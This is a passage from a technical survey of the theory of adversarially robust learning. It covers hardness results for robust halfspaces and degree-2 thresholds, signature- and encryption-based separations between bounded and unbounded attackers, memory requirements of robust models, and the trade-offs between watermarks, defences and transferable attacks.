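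Proper learners have also become faster. For Gaussian inputs, the best earlier running time was $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^4)}$. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) comes close to the best improper running time, and matches it when $\varepsilon\ge1/\log d$. If an error of a constant times opt is acceptable, *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) gives a learner that runs in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. This learner outputs a halfspace, so an attacker with a small budget can change the answer on only a few inputs.

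### Thresholds of degree 2

A *polynomial threshold function* of degree $k$ outputs the sign of a polynomial of degree at most $k$. Halfspaces are the degree-1 case. The classifier that separates two concentric spheres by distance from the centre has degree 2. Without an attacker or label noise, polynomial threshold functions of any fixed degree $k$ are easy to learn, because the learner can treat each product of at most $k$ coordinates as a new coordinate and look for a halfspace.

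Degree-2 threshold functions are much harder to learn when an attacker can perturb the inputs. The ellipsoid method requires finding attacks on its candidate functions, and finding the best $\ell_\infty$ attack on a degree-2 function means maximising a quadratic polynomial over a cube, which is NP-hard. Awasthi and colleagues relax the problem by replacing each coordinate of the perturbation with a vector of length at most $\rho$, and each product with an inner product. An efficient algorithm can solve the relaxed problem, and a random projection turns the vectors back into numbers. These numbers behave like Gaussian variables with standard deviation at most $\rho$, so the largest of $n$ is typically no more than about $\rho\sqrt{2\ln n}$, or $3.7\rho$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

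This procedure either finds an attack that slightly exceeds the budget or proves that no attack exists within it. If some degree-2 function makes no errors under attacks with budget $\rho$, the resulting learner finds one that makes no errors under attacks with budget $\rho/O(\sqrt{\log n})$. Awasthi and colleagues also adapted the relaxation to attack a two-layer neural network trained to be robust on MNIST. The adapted method found adversarial examples for 244 of 800 images on which a standard gradient-based attack had failed.

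If NP ≠ RP, a proper learner can't avoid some loss of budget. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a quadratic form $x^TAx$, where $A$ has zeros on its diagonal, is below a number $s$ for every vector $x$ of $\pm1$s. It sets the budget to $\rho=1/s$, adds a coordinate $z$, and uses the classifier that outputs the sign of $x^TAx-z$. The input $x=0$, $z=2\rho$ has label $-1$. An attacker can lower $z$ to $\rho$ and set each coordinate of $x$ to $\pm\rho$, which makes the quadratic form $\rho^2$ times its value at a vector of $\pm1$s. The attack fails exactly when the form is below $\rho/\rho^2=s$ at every vector of $\pm1$s.

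Adding roughly $n^2$ labelled points forces all degree-2 functions that fit them to have similar coefficients, so a learner that could find a robust one whenever one exists would solve the original problem. Under an assumption slightly stronger than NP ≠ RP, even approximating that problem is hard, so the unavoidable loss of budget grows at least as fast as some power of $\log n$. If the output must withstand the full budget, no efficient learner can guarantee a degree-2 function with robust risk below 1/4, even when one with zero robust risk exists.

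### When improper learning helps

| Class | Label noise | Norm | Cause of hardness | Does improper output help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | None | Any with an efficient separation oracle | None, polynomial time | Not needed |
| Halfspaces | Random | Any $\ell_p$ | None, polynomial time | Not needed |
| Halfspaces | Arbitrary | $\ell_2$ | Label noise and proper output | Yes for ordinary error, open for robust risk |
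| Halfspaces | Arbitrary | $\ell_\infty$ | Label noise, perhaps also robustness | Open |
| Halfspaces, log-concave inputs | Arbitrary | $\ell_2$ | Label noise | Gives robustness at no extra cost |
| Degree-2 thresholds | None | $\ell_\infty$ | Robustness and proper output | Yes on the $n^2$-point tasks, open in general |

The last row follows from a nearest-neighbour argument. The reduction for degree 2 uses a uniform distribution on roughly $n^2$ points, so an improper learner can collect nearly all of them and give each new input the label of the nearest stored point in $\ell_\infty$ distance. Suppose the attacker moves a stored point $x$ to $z$, and the nearest stored point to $z$ has the other label. Then $z$ is within $\rho$ of both points, so no classifier can be robust at both. Therefore, whenever a robust degree-2 function exists, the nearest-neighbour rule is robust at every stored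 point.

This rule doesn't work for every distribution, because a new input may be far from all the stored ones. But it shows that the NP-hardness proof is about finding a robust polynomial, since robust prediction on the same data is easy. The proofs for the cryptographic tasks are broader and cover every efficient learner, whatever form its output takes.

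## Digital signatures as protection against attackers with limited computing power

In the tasks described so far, limited computing power handicaps the learner. It can also handicap the attacker, who may be unable to find a successful perturbation even if one exists. Coding theorists used this idea to correct more errors years before anyone tried it on classifiers.

### Channels with limited computing power

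In coding theory, a sender encodes a message, a channel changes some of the bits, and a receiver tries to recover the message. The usual worst-case model lets the channel choose which bits to change and puts no limit on its computing power. In this model, unique decoding can correct errors in at most a quarter of the bits. In 1994, Richard Lipton proposed a channel that chooses its errors just as freely but must do so in polynomial time.

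Micali, Peikert and colleagues showed in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* (2005) that a receiver can recover a message even when nearly half of the bits are wrong, if the channel that corrupts them has limited computing power. The sender has a secret signing key, and everyone else, including the channel, knows the matching public key. The sender adds a counter to each message, signs both, and encodes them together with the signature. The receiver uses list decoding to get a short list of candidates, discards those without a valid signature, and chooses the one with the highest counter.

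The original message is always on the list. The channel can add others, but a message the sender never signed would need a forged signature. An old message could appear with its genuine signature, which is why the sender needs the counter.

A channel with unlimited computing power could still defeat this scheme by changing about a quarter of the bits. It would forge a signature on another message and move the string midway between the two codewords. A channel with limited computing power can't forge the signature.

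The receiver has to know the sender's public key in advance. Silbak and Wichs point out that all earlier codes for bounded channels either need a trusted setup like this or work only against channels with less computing power than the code itself. The same difficulty arises for classifiers.

### Fast attacks when the coordinates are independent

In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) gave an early, discouraging result for classifiers whose inputs have independent coordinates, such as uniformly random bit strings. They used exact-in-the-ball risk and measured the attacker's budget by the number of coordinates changed. Diochnos and colleagues had proved only that errors exist close to most uniformly random strings, and Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed how to find them in polynomial time.

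The attacker goes through the coordinates in order and, at each step, estimates the probability that the classifier would err if all later coordinates were random. If some value of the next coordinate would raise this probability by at least a fixed amount, the attacker chooses the best such value. It also replaces the coordinate if the present value would lower the probability by that amount. Otherwise it leaves the coordinate alone. These estimates require only random inputs and a way to look up the classifier's answers and the true labels.

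For a classifier with ordinary error $\varepsilon$, the attack reaches a risk of $1-\delta$ with an average of at most

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{n\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

changes. For 10,000 bits, an error of 10% and a target risk of 99%, this is about 4,600. But for an error of 1%, the bound is larger than the whole input until $n$ reaches about 212,000.

The attack is weak because it uses the same threshold at every step. Suppose the probability of an error is 0.001, and the next bit would reduce it to 0. An attacker that ignores such small differences may lose its only chance of causing an error, but one that reacts to all of them changes too many bits. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, solved this by using ratios instead of differences. Their attacker changes a bit if doing so can multiply the probability of an error by at least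 $e^\lambda$, or if keeping the bit's present value would divide that probability by at least the same factor.

An idealised attacker who knows these probabilities exactly always ends at an error. The logarithm of the probability then rises from $\ln\varepsilon$ to 0 over the course of the attack. Each change adds at least $\lambda$ compared with leaving the bit alone, while the randomness of the bits costs at most $\lambda^2/2$ per step on average. If $K$ is the average number of changes, then

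$$\lambda K-\frac{n\lambda^2}{2}\le\ln\frac1\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad K\le\sqrt{2n\ln\frac1\varepsilon}$$

for the best choice of $\lambda$. With 10,000 bits and an error of 1%, this is about 303 changes. By comparison, the existence proof guarantees an error within about 234 flips of 99% of inputs. The real attacker estimates the probabilities by sampling and gives up in the rare cases where they become too small to estimate. It needs on the order of $\sqrt{n\ln(1/\varepsilon\delta)}$ changes, which is the best possible up to a constant.

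For inputs with independent coordinates, restricting the attacker to polynomial time gives almost no protection. Etesami and colleagues extended this result to Gaussian inputs when the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. They also found that an efficient general attack has to look up the labels of points far outside the perturbation budget, even though its output is within the budget.

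The attack depends on the parts of the input being independent. If one part is a digital signature on the rest, random bits will almost never complete a valid signature, so the attacker's estimates are useless.

### A game between challenger and attacker

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody were also among the researchers who found a positive answer. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, define robustness by a game, as cryptographers do for encryption and signatures:

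1. The challenger draws a training sample and runs the learner on it to get a classifier $h$.
2. The challenger draws a fresh example $(x,y)$ and gives it to the attacker.
3. The attacker can submit inputs to $h$ and draw further random examples. It then outputs an input $x'$.

In tamper detection, the classifier may output a special symbol $\star$ instead of a label to signal that an input looks altered. If the attacker leaves the input unchanged, it wins when $h(x)\neq y$, so $\star$ counts as an error. If the attacker changes the input, it wins only if $x'$ is within the budget and $h(x')$ is neither $y$ nor $\star$. Without the separate rule for unchanged inputs, a classifier that always outputs $\star$ would have zero risk.

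The risk against a class of attackers is the highest winning probability of any attacker in the class. For unbounded attackers and a classifier that never outputs $\star$, this is the constant-in-the-ball risk. A classifier has computational risk at most $R$ if every attacker of polynomial size wins with probability at most $R$ plus a negligible amount (smaller than any inverse polynomial).

Garg and colleagues point out that a false claim of computational robustness is easy to refute. If the learner and the source of examples are efficient, anyone who has found an attack can prove it by playing the game and winning more often than the claim allows.

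### A new key for every input

Leslie Lamport's one-time signatures, from 1979, use a one-way function $f$ to protect a single bit. The signer chooses two random strings $r_0$ and $r_1$, keeps them secret, and publishes $f(r_0)$ and $f(r_1)$ as the verification key. The signature on a bit $b$ is $r_b$, which anyone can check by applying $f$. To change the bit and forge a signature on the new one, an attacker would have to invert $f$. An attacker with unlimited time can invert it by trying every string. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) starts from a signed bit to study how many parameters a robust classifier needs.

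Garg and colleagues apply the same idea to whole inputs. They start with any classifier $h$ that has ordinary error $\alpha$ and that an attacker can fool with a few flips. In their first attempt, they sign every input $x$ with a single secret key. The new classifier checks the signature before it applies $h$, and outputs $\star$ if the check fails.

This has two drawbacks. The classifier needs the verification key, but a learner normally receives only examples. Allowing extra information would make the problem trivial, because that information could be the description of a robust classifier. Also, nobody without the secret key could generate examples.

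Both drawbacks disappear if every input has its own key pair and includes its own verification key. Anyone can then generate examples, and the classifier can read the key from the input. But an attacker can now look for a key pair whose verification key is close to the original one, and use its secret key to sign an altered input. The usual definition of a secure signature scheme does not exclude this, because it does not constrain how many bits separate one key from another.

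Garg and colleagues therefore encode the verification key with an error-correcting code. An input of the new task has the form

$$\big(x,\ \sigma,\ C(vk)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a signature on $x$ and $C(vk)$ is the encoded verification key. The classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. It outputs $h(x)$ if the signature is valid and $\star$ otherwise.

The encoded key has $m$ bits, and the decoder can correct any $m/8$ flips, as in the pseudorandom-function task. The signature has $\ell$ bits, where $\ell$ grows only like a fixed power of $\log m$. Signatures this short exist if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert.

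### Why only an unbounded attacker succeeds

Suppose a bounded attacker wins by flipping at most $m/8$ bits. The decoder still recovers the original key $vk$. Since the classifier's answer is not $\star$ (or the attacker changed nothing), the signature $\sigma'$ in the altered input is valid for the altered string $x'$ under $vk$. There are two cases.

- **The attacker has not changed $x$.** The classifier outputs $h(x)$, which is wrong with probability $\alpha$. The attacker has gained nothing.
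- **The attacker has changed $x$.** Then $\sigma'$ is a forgery, a valid signature on a string that the signer never signed.

Forgeries are rare because a forger could use the attacker to break the signature scheme. The forger receives a verification key and may ask for one signature. It draws an example $(x,y)$ of the original task, asks for a signature on $x$, encodes the key, and runs the attacker on the result. Whenever the attacker wins in the second way, the forger has broken the scheme. If the scheme is secure, this happens with negligible probability, so the attacker's total probability of winning is at most $\alpha$ plus a negligible amount. The classifier contains no secrets, so the bound also holds for an attacker who knows its full description.

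Suppose an unbounded attacker could fool the original classifier by flipping $\rho$ bits of $x$. It makes the same flips here, then tries all $2^\ell$ possible signatures until it finds one that is valid for the new string. One must exist, since the signer could have signed that string. Replacing the old signature takes at most $\ell$ flips, so the attack needs at most $\rho+\ell$ flips.

For example, suppose $x$ has 1,000 bits, the signature has 500, the encoded key has 80,000, and flipping ten bits of $x$ makes $h$ misclassify it. An attacker with unlimited computing power then needs at most 510 flips, whereas one with limited computing power gains nothing even with 10,000.

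That number is a fraction of the encoded key, not of the original input, so it is less impressive than it seems. With 10,000 flips, the attacker could change every bit of $x$ ten times. In the theorem, the original task stays fixed while the key grows, so the designer can make the scheme tolerate any desired number of flips by using a long enough key.

The proof assumes that the signatures are secure. Some assumption about computational hardness is unavoidable, because Garg and colleagues also prove that any noticeable gap of this kind implies that some NP problems are hard on average.

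### The classifier behind the signature is still fragile

One objection is that the signature authenticates the input but does nothing to improve the classifier. The proof uses only the ordinary error of $h$, so it holds however fragile $h$ is. An attacker who flips one bit of $x$ can't produce a wrong label but can almost always force the classifier to output $\star$. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, which can set a suspicious email aside, but Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't acceptable for a system that has to react to a traffic sign in real time.

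The data must also be signed before the attacker can alter them. If a vandal puts a sticker on a stop sign, a camera that signs its pictures will sign a picture of the altered sign. Spammers write their own emails and could sign them too. Since every input includes its own key, a valid signature isn't evidence of who produced the input.

Anyone who can add a signature and a long encoded key to $x$ could instead add an encoded copy of $x$, which the classifier would decode and pass to $h$. This would be a simpler and stronger practical defence. In the example, an 80,000-bit copy would let the classifier keep the same label after any 10,000 flips, even against an unbounded attacker and without $\star$.

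Garg and colleagues reply that their result is an existence proof. They write that there was previously no provable evidence that computational hardness could help robust learning at all. An artificial task is enough to show that it can, but the encoded copy would not show this, because it stops both kinds of attacker. Their paper leaves open whether anything similar is possible for a natural task such as image classification.

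They suggest that a bounded attacker might also fail to find successful perturbations in natural tasks, because a high-dimensional input can be altered in exponentially many ways. This isn't very convincing by itself, since uniformly random strings also have exponentially many perturbations, and the attack of Etesami and colleagues finds a successful one quickly.

### A classifier that always gives a label

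Being allowed to output $\star$ helps less against unbounded attackers. Florian Tramèr showed in 2022 that detecting their adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them robustly if computing time doesn't matter, as Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss recount in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025). To rule out that the whole benefit of signatures against bounded attackers comes from $\star$, Garg and colleagues constructed a second task, in which the classifier always outputs 0 or 1.

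In this task the label depends on whether a signature is valid. Let $x$ be a random string and $y$ a fair coin flip. If $y=1$, let $\sigma$ be a valid signature on $x$ under a fresh key. If $y=0$, let $\sigma$ be a random string of the same length that is not a valid signature. The input is

$$\big(C(x),\ \underbrace{\sigma,\sigma,\dots,\sigma}_{m},\ C(vk)\big),$$

where $C(x)$ and $C(vk)$ have $m$ bits each. The classifier decodes $x$ and $vk$, and outputs 1 if at least one of the $m$ copies is a valid signature on $x$. On unaltered inputs it is always correct.

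A bounded attacker with $m/8$ flips can't change the decoded $x$ or $vk$. To turn a 1 into a 0, it would have to damage all $m$ copies, which takes at least $m$ flips. To turn a 0 into a 1, it would have to produce a valid signature without having seen one under this key. The computational risk is therefore negligible.

An unbounded attacker can search for a valid signature and write it over one of the copies, which takes at most $\ell$ flips. This works on every input with label 0, so under this attack the classifier outputs 1 for every input and its risk is 1/2.

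The repetition makes each input very long, about 40 million bits when $m=80{,}000$ and $\ell=500$. The construction also no longer works as a wrapper around an existing task.

A more serious limitation is that the risk of 1/2 is a property of this particular classifier, and a small change removes it. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 only if more than half of the copies are valid. An attacker with $m/8$ flips can alter at most an eighth of the copies, so the majority stays the same. The same task therefore has an efficient classifier with no risk, even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Garg and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that a gap for one classifier doesn't rule out a robust classifier for the same task.

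### Wrapping a task that is hard to learn robustly

To get a result about every efficient learner, Garg and colleagues apply their first construction to a task that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly. One such task is the pseudorandom-function task of Degwekar and colleagues. Each input contains a coordinate that reveals the label and a codeword that only the holder of a secret key can classify. The construction adds a signature that covers both.

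This task is now easy against computationally bounded attackers. The learner can output a classifier that checks the signature and then reads the coordinate that reveals the label. An attacker would have to forge a signature for the altered input to erase that coordinate.

An unbounded attacker can forge signatures. It leaves inputs of class 0 alone. In inputs of class 1, it sets the label-revealing coordinate to 0 and replaces the signature with a forged one, which takes at most $\ell+1$ flips. Every input then has a 0 in that coordinate and a valid signature. An efficiently learned classifier can't tell the two classes apart, because anyone can add fresh keys and signatures to examples of the original task, so a learner that succeeded on the attacked inputs would also succeed on the original task.

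Outputting $\star$ doesn't help either. Suppose the classifier outputs 0 on a fraction $p$ of these inputs, which must be nearly the same fraction in both classes. The attacker wins on class 1 when the output is 0. It wins on class 0 when the output is anything else, since those inputs are unaltered and $\star$ counts as an error. If both classes are equally common, the risk is about

$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12 .$$

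The paper's corollary gives a risk of almost 1, but this can't be right for two equally common labels, because a classifier that always outputs 0 has a risk of only 1/2.

Whether an efficient learner can succeed at this task therefore depends on the limit on the attacker's computing power. Gluch and colleagues make the stronger claim that no classifier in this work is robust against unbounded attackers, but the corollary covers only classifiers that an efficient learner can find. In the pseudorandom-function version, the key holder's classifier can ignore the added signature and stay as robust as before, even against unbounded attackers.

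## Memory and computing budgets of attacker and defender

The results so far distinguish only between polynomial and unlimited computing power. They leave open how much memory a robust classifier needs, and how much more computing power one side must have to beat the other.

### Robustness can require a larger model

*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* measures the size of a model by the number of bits needed to store its learned parameters. The simplest task in the paper has a secret string $P$ of $\alpha$ bits. The label of an input $x$ is the parity of the bits of $x$ at the positions where $P$ has a 1, written $\langle x,P\rangle$. Gaussian elimination finds $P$ from slightly more than $\alpha$ examples, but if $P$ is uniformly random, no learner can compress it. Storing most of $P$ doesn't help much either, because a model with 990 of 1,000 bits can determine the label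 only when $x$ is 0 at all ten missing positions, which happens for one input in 1,024.

Now let a pseudorandom generator produce $P$ from a seed of $\lambda$ bits. A learner with unlimited time can find the seed and store it instead of $P$, but an efficient learner still needs about $\alpha$ bits. Otherwise we could test whether a given string is pseudorandom by generating examples from it, running the learner and checking whether its short model predicts the labels. The model that stores the seed is hard to find but quick to evaluate, since it can recompute $P$ from the seed.

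Robustness requires a second, longer secret string $Q$ of $\beta$ bits. The input is now $C(U)+Q$, added bitwise modulo 2, where $U$ is a random message and $C$ is an error-correcting code. The label is $\langle U,P\rangle$. A model that stores both strings can subtract $Q$, decode $U$ and compute the label, even after an attacker has flipped some bits.

Without an attacker, $Q$ is almost irrelevant. If the code begins with a copy of $U$, the label is a parity of some of the first $\alpha$ input bits, possibly reversed, so a model needs only $P$ and one more bit. But if $U$ has 1,000 bits, this parity covers about 500 of them, and an attacker who flips each bit with probability 5% reduces the model's accuracy to within $10^{-23}$ of 1/2. In general, a model much shorter than $Q$ can't distinguish the attacked input from a random string. If $Q$ is pseudorandom too, a learner with unlimited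 computation again needs only a seed, while an efficient one needs about $\beta$ bits.

In this version, the inputs are as long as the secret strings. To shorten them, the construction puts a small random seed in each input, which selects the roughly $n$ positions of the secret strings that matter for that input. If one-way functions exist, then for any polynomials $n<\alpha<\beta$ in $\lambda$ there is a task with inputs of about $n$ bits and a robust model of about $\lambda$ bits. Efficient learners for this task need about $\alpha$ bits for ordinary accuracy and $\beta$ for robustness. With $n=\lambda=1{,}000$, $\alpha=\lambda^2$ and $\beta=\lambda^3$, and ignoring constants, the smallest robust model takes a thousand bits, an efficient ordinary learner needs a million and an efficient robust learner needs a billion.

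### A bounded attacker makes small models sufficient

The same paper combines a secret string with digital signatures to show that limiting the attacker's computing power can reduce the size of a robust model. The label is a random bit $b$, and the input is

$$\big(C(vk),\ L(b,\sigma),\ C(b+\langle u,P\rangle),\ C(u)\big).$$

Here $vk$ is a fresh verification key, $\sigma$ is a signature on $b$, $u$ is a random string and $L$ is a list-decodable code. The input contains the label twice, once with a signature and once masked by $P$.

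Against a bounded attacker, the classifier can work like the receiver of Micali and colleagues, which list-decodes a message and keeps the candidate with a valid signature. It has a constant number of parameters because it has nothing to learn. It also never needs to output $\star$, although it would sometimes need to in a simpler version of the task that leaves $b$ and $\sigma$ unencoded.

An unbounded attacker can forge a signature on $1-b$, so both bits can appear on the list with valid signatures. The masked copy of $b$ is then the only evidence of which bit is correct, and a classifier can't read it without $P$. Any robust model therefore needs about $\alpha$ bits of memory.

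An efficient learner can still produce such a model by Gaussian elimination, so the stronger attacker here only increases the resources that robustness requires. In the wrapped task of the previous section, no efficient learner could withstand an unbounded attacker.

It is unclear whether these results help explain the size of practical models. All the extra memory in these tasks is used to store random strings, which seems closer to memorising a codebook than to recognising objects. The paper leaves open whether anything similar happens in real-world problems. Bubeck and Sellke argued in 2021 that robustness can require more parameters even when computing time is unlimited.

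### When the distance measure is unknown during training

A small model may also fail because its designer doesn't know which changes the attacker will be able to make. In *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020), Nico Döttling and colleagues constructed a task that a small classifier can solve robustly if the designer knows during training which distance measure will limit the attacker's changes. No small classifier can solve it robustly if someone chooses the measure afterwards.

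The masked labels from the last task illustrate the effect. Suppose there are 100 secret strings $P_1,\dots,P_{100}$ of a million bits each, and every input contains 100 copies of $b$, each masked by a different string. Under the $i$-th distance measure, changes to the $i$-th copy add a lot of distance and changes to the others add none. A designer who knows $i$ can store $P_i$ alone, in a million bits, but one who doesn't has to prepare for all 100 measures. If the model has only 50 million bits, it must lack a large part of some string $P_j$, and an attacker under the $j$-th measure can erase every copy except the one masked by $P_j$.

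Döttling and colleagues connect their task to cryptography in the *bounded-storage model*, which limits an eavesdropper's memory instead of computing time. Two parties who share a short key use it to select a few positions from a huge public random string. An eavesdropper who could store only part of the string doesn't know enough of the selected bits to recover the message, even with unlimited time later. A small classifier is in a similar position, since training fixes what it stores before it is clear what it will need. The inputs in the parity tasks are shortened with a position-selecting method that Salil Vadhan developed for this kind of cryptography.

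### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) sets up a contest between two parties with explicit budgets for computing time. Each party is a circuit whose budget is its number of logic gates. There is no perturbation budget, so an attacker may submit any inputs that look like natural data to the opponent. Both parties know the general learning task but learn about the particular distribution and labelling function only from examples.

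A *watermark* lets the owner of a model prove that someone has copied it. The owner trains a classifier with error at most $\varepsilon$ and prepares a batch of test inputs. Someone who has the classifier but only a small budget can't distinguish these inputs from natural ones and gets more than a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of them wrong. Someone with the owner's budget who trained a model independently can achieve error at most $2\varepsilon$ on them.

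In a *defence*, the defender publishes a classifier with error at most $\varepsilon$, and the attacker replies with a batch of inputs. The defender must rarely raise an alarm on natural batches, but must raise one on the attacker's batch if the classifier's error on it exceeds $7\varepsilon$.

A *transferable attack* is a batch of inputs that the attacker prepares without seeing any model. Every defender within the budget gets more than a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of them wrong and can't distinguish them from natural inputs.

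Głuch and colleagues proved that every classification task that a circuit of size $S$ can learn to error $\varepsilon$ has at least one of the three, with these budgets:

| Scheme | Budget of the party that succeeds | Budget of the opponents it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | $S$ | Below about $\sqrt S/\log S$ |
| Defence | Order $S$ | Below about $\sqrt S/\log S$ |
| Transferable attack | $S$ | $S$ |

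The square root comes from the proof, which treats watermarking as a zero-sum game. One side chooses a circuit to create watermarks, and the other chooses a circuit to remove them. The best strategy may be to choose at random among exponentially many circuits. Lipton and Young showed in 1994 that if each circuit has $s$ gates, a random choice among about $s\log s$ of them is nearly as good. A single circuit containing all of these has about $s^2\log^2 s$ gates, so a party needs roughly the square of its opponent's budget to use this strategy.

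If removal succeeds often enough, the defender can use the remover's strategy as a defence, running it in private and raising an alarm if its answers differ too much from the published classifier's. If removal fails, the test inputs are either a watermark or, when even an independently trained model can't answer them, a transferable attack. Głuch and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that a defender facing an attacker with budget $T$ should use a budget of about $T^2$. If a defence with that budget fails, a transferable attack may be the reason.

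### Attacks on an encrypted boundary

A transferable attack needs difficult inputs that are hard to recognise as unusual. Głuch and colleagues constructed such an attack with *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data and obtain an encrypted result without the secret key. Their task is to decide on which side of an unknown line through a circle's centre a point on the circle lies. Half of the inputs are plain points, and the rest are encrypted points, for which the answer must also be encrypted.

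The attacker learns the line to within an error of $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon$ time. It then chooses and encrypts a point close to its estimated line. The defender can still run its classifier on the encrypted point, but can't tell that the point is difficult.

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.01$. A defender with a budget of order $1/\varepsilon^2=10{,}000$ can reduce its error to about $10\varepsilon^2$, or 0.1% of all points. But these errors lie near the true line, within the 1% of points from which the attacker chooses, so the defender gets about 10% of the encrypted attack points wrong. The attacker must send plain points half the time to match the natural data, which leaves an overall error of about 5%, above the required 2%. The attack works even though the defender's budget is much larger than the attacker's.

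This example doesn't quite fit the theorem, which is about classification. Encryption is randomised, so an encrypted input has many correct answers.

### Classification without the watermark

Głuch continued this work with Goldwasser and Struss, publishing as Gluch. In the current version of their paper, they show that the watermark isn't needed as a third possibility for classification tasks. If a circuit of size about $\sqrt S/(4\log S)$ can learn the task, there is either a transferable attack of size $O(S)$ against defenders with a budget of about $\sqrt S/\log S$, or a defence of size $O(S)$ against attackers with three quarters of that budget. As in the 2024 theorem, the guarantee may fail at some input sizes. Taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constants in $O(S)$, an attack of $10^{12}$ gates would face defenders with about 25,000 gates, and a defence of the same size would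 face attackers with about 19,000.

The definition of a defence is now weaker. The defender publishes a classifier and a rule for flagging inputs, but keeps the random choices behind the rule private. The defence succeeds if the classifier answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly, or if the rule flags them at a different rate from natural inputs. The definition doesn't limit how often the rule flags natural inputs.

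When the ordinary error is 1%, the theorem guarantees either a transferable attack or a defence. The attack makes every defender err on at least 10% of its inputs, and any defender flags those inputs at a rate less than one percentage point from the natural rate. The defence either keeps the error under attack below 25% or flags the attack's inputs at a rate at least 0.005 percentage points from the natural rate. If the defence flags about half of natural inputs, it would take on the order of 100 million inputs to notice such a difference, so it may be of little practical use. These numbers are still much better than those from the 2024 theorem, which allows flag rates to differ by up to 80 percentage points for the same 10% attack.

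The transferable attack needs about $S$ gates and defeats defenders with about $\sqrt S$ gates, so a defender with $S$ gates might still withstand it. Gluch and colleagues argue that the result is good news either way, because a defender can either use the defence or stop looking for one, but this is too optimistic for a defender with the same budget as the attacker.

They also give a simpler example of a transferable attack that needs only public-key encryption. A natural input contains a bit $y$ both in plain form and encrypted, and its label is $y$. The ordinary classifier reads the plain bit. For unnatural inputs, the true label is the encrypted bit. An attacker can encrypt a random bit and put an independent random bit next to it. An efficient defender cannot tell whether the two bits match, or predict the encrypted bit better than by guessing, so it errs on about half of the attacker's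 inputs.

The same trick makes any classification task vulnerable. We can append an encrypted 0 to every natural input and define the new label as the old one plus the encrypted bit, modulo 2. Natural labels stay the same, but an attacker can make the true label unpredictable by encrypting a random bit instead. Both examples depend on how the designer chooses to label inputs that never occur naturally. As with exact-in-the-ball risk, it is debatable whether a classifier should be judged on such labels.

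Some simple tasks have a defence that works against attackers with any budget. Suppose the classifier has to learn a threshold on a line, with label 0 below it and 1 above it. The defender flags every input between the highest training example with label 0 and the lowest with label 1. The classifier can be wrong only in this gap, and with enough examples, natural inputs seldom fall into it.

### Detection and mitigation

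An earlier version of the paper compared two ways to respond to an attack. In *defence by detection*, the defender fixes the model in advance and tries to recognise suspicious inputs. In *defence by mitigation*, the defender can also compute a better answer after seeing the input.

For classification, detection and mitigation are equivalent up to constant factors. Any detection method counts as mitigation if the defender keeps the answers of the published model $f$. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender compares the mitigated answers with $f$'s and raises an alarm if they differ on more than a fraction $4\varepsilon$ of the batch. On natural batches, both sets of answers usually have error at most $2\varepsilon$, so there are few false alarms. If $f$ errs on more than $7\varepsilon$ of a batch and there is no alarm, the mitigated answers must be wrong on more than $3\varepsilon$,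 which is rare for a good mitigation method.

This argument fails for generative tasks, where a prompt can have many valid answers. Two poems written for the same prompt can differ completely and both be good, so a disagreement between answers doesn't show that either is wrong.

The current version proves that, for some generative tasks, defences that recompute their answers (*active defences*) exist while defences with a fixed model do not. The earlier version had shown this only for budgets counted in training examples, and the current one also covers computing time. The theorems formally support the observation of Zaremba and colleagues (2025) that language models can become more robust if they compute longer before answering.

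### Continuing a long computation

The task for computing time is based on a long calculation that more processors cannot speed up much. An input at level $\ell$ contains the state of the calculation after $\ell$ steps and a proof that this state is correct. A valid answer contains a correct state at least $\sqrt\ell$ steps further on, with its own proof. For example, an input at level 10,000 needs an answer at level 10,100 or higher. Natural inputs have level $\ell$ with probability about $2^{-\ell}$, so a model can achieve a low ordinary error by answering only the lowest few levels correctly.

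The proofs use *incrementally verifiable computation*. Each proof is short and quick to check, and anyone who carries out one more step of the calculation can update the proof without starting again. The proofs prevent an attacker from making up a state and assigning it a very high level, so the attacker has to do the calculation or get a state from someone who has done it.

Half of the inputs are encrypted. The encryption hides their level, so the defender can't flag an input for being unusually advanced. Because the encryption is homomorphic, the defender can still continue the calculation and update the proof without decrypting anything.

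To attack a fixed model, the attacker submits a low-level input, receives an answer at a higher level and submits that answer as the next input. Climbing from level 1 to level one million takes about 2,000 calls. If the defender spent $S$ steps on training, the model can't contain states far beyond level $S$, so after roughly $\sqrt S$ calls the attacker finds an input that the model usually answers wrongly. The attacker then sends a fresh encryption of that input half the time and a natural plain input otherwise. The model errs on at least about a quarter of the attacker's inputs, and no efficient rule can distinguish them from natural ones.

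The model might perform better on encrypted inputs than on plain ones. To rule this out, the task uses *identity-based* encryption, in which different identities have different secret keys but share one set of public parameters. The natural examples include secret keys for some identities, so the attacker can encrypt a test input for one of them, submit it to the model, decrypt the answer and check the proof. The final input uses a new identity.

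An active defender takes the state in the attacker's input, which is at some level $\ell$, and continues the calculation for another $\sqrt\ell$ steps. An attacker with a budget of order $S$ can't reach a level far above $S$, even with the defender's published model, so roughly $\sqrt S$ extra steps are enough for the defender. For $S=10^{12}$, that is about a million steps per input, ignoring polynomial factors in the input length. The exact exponent is slightly above 1/2 because the theorem assumes only that parallel computing gives a limited speed-up.

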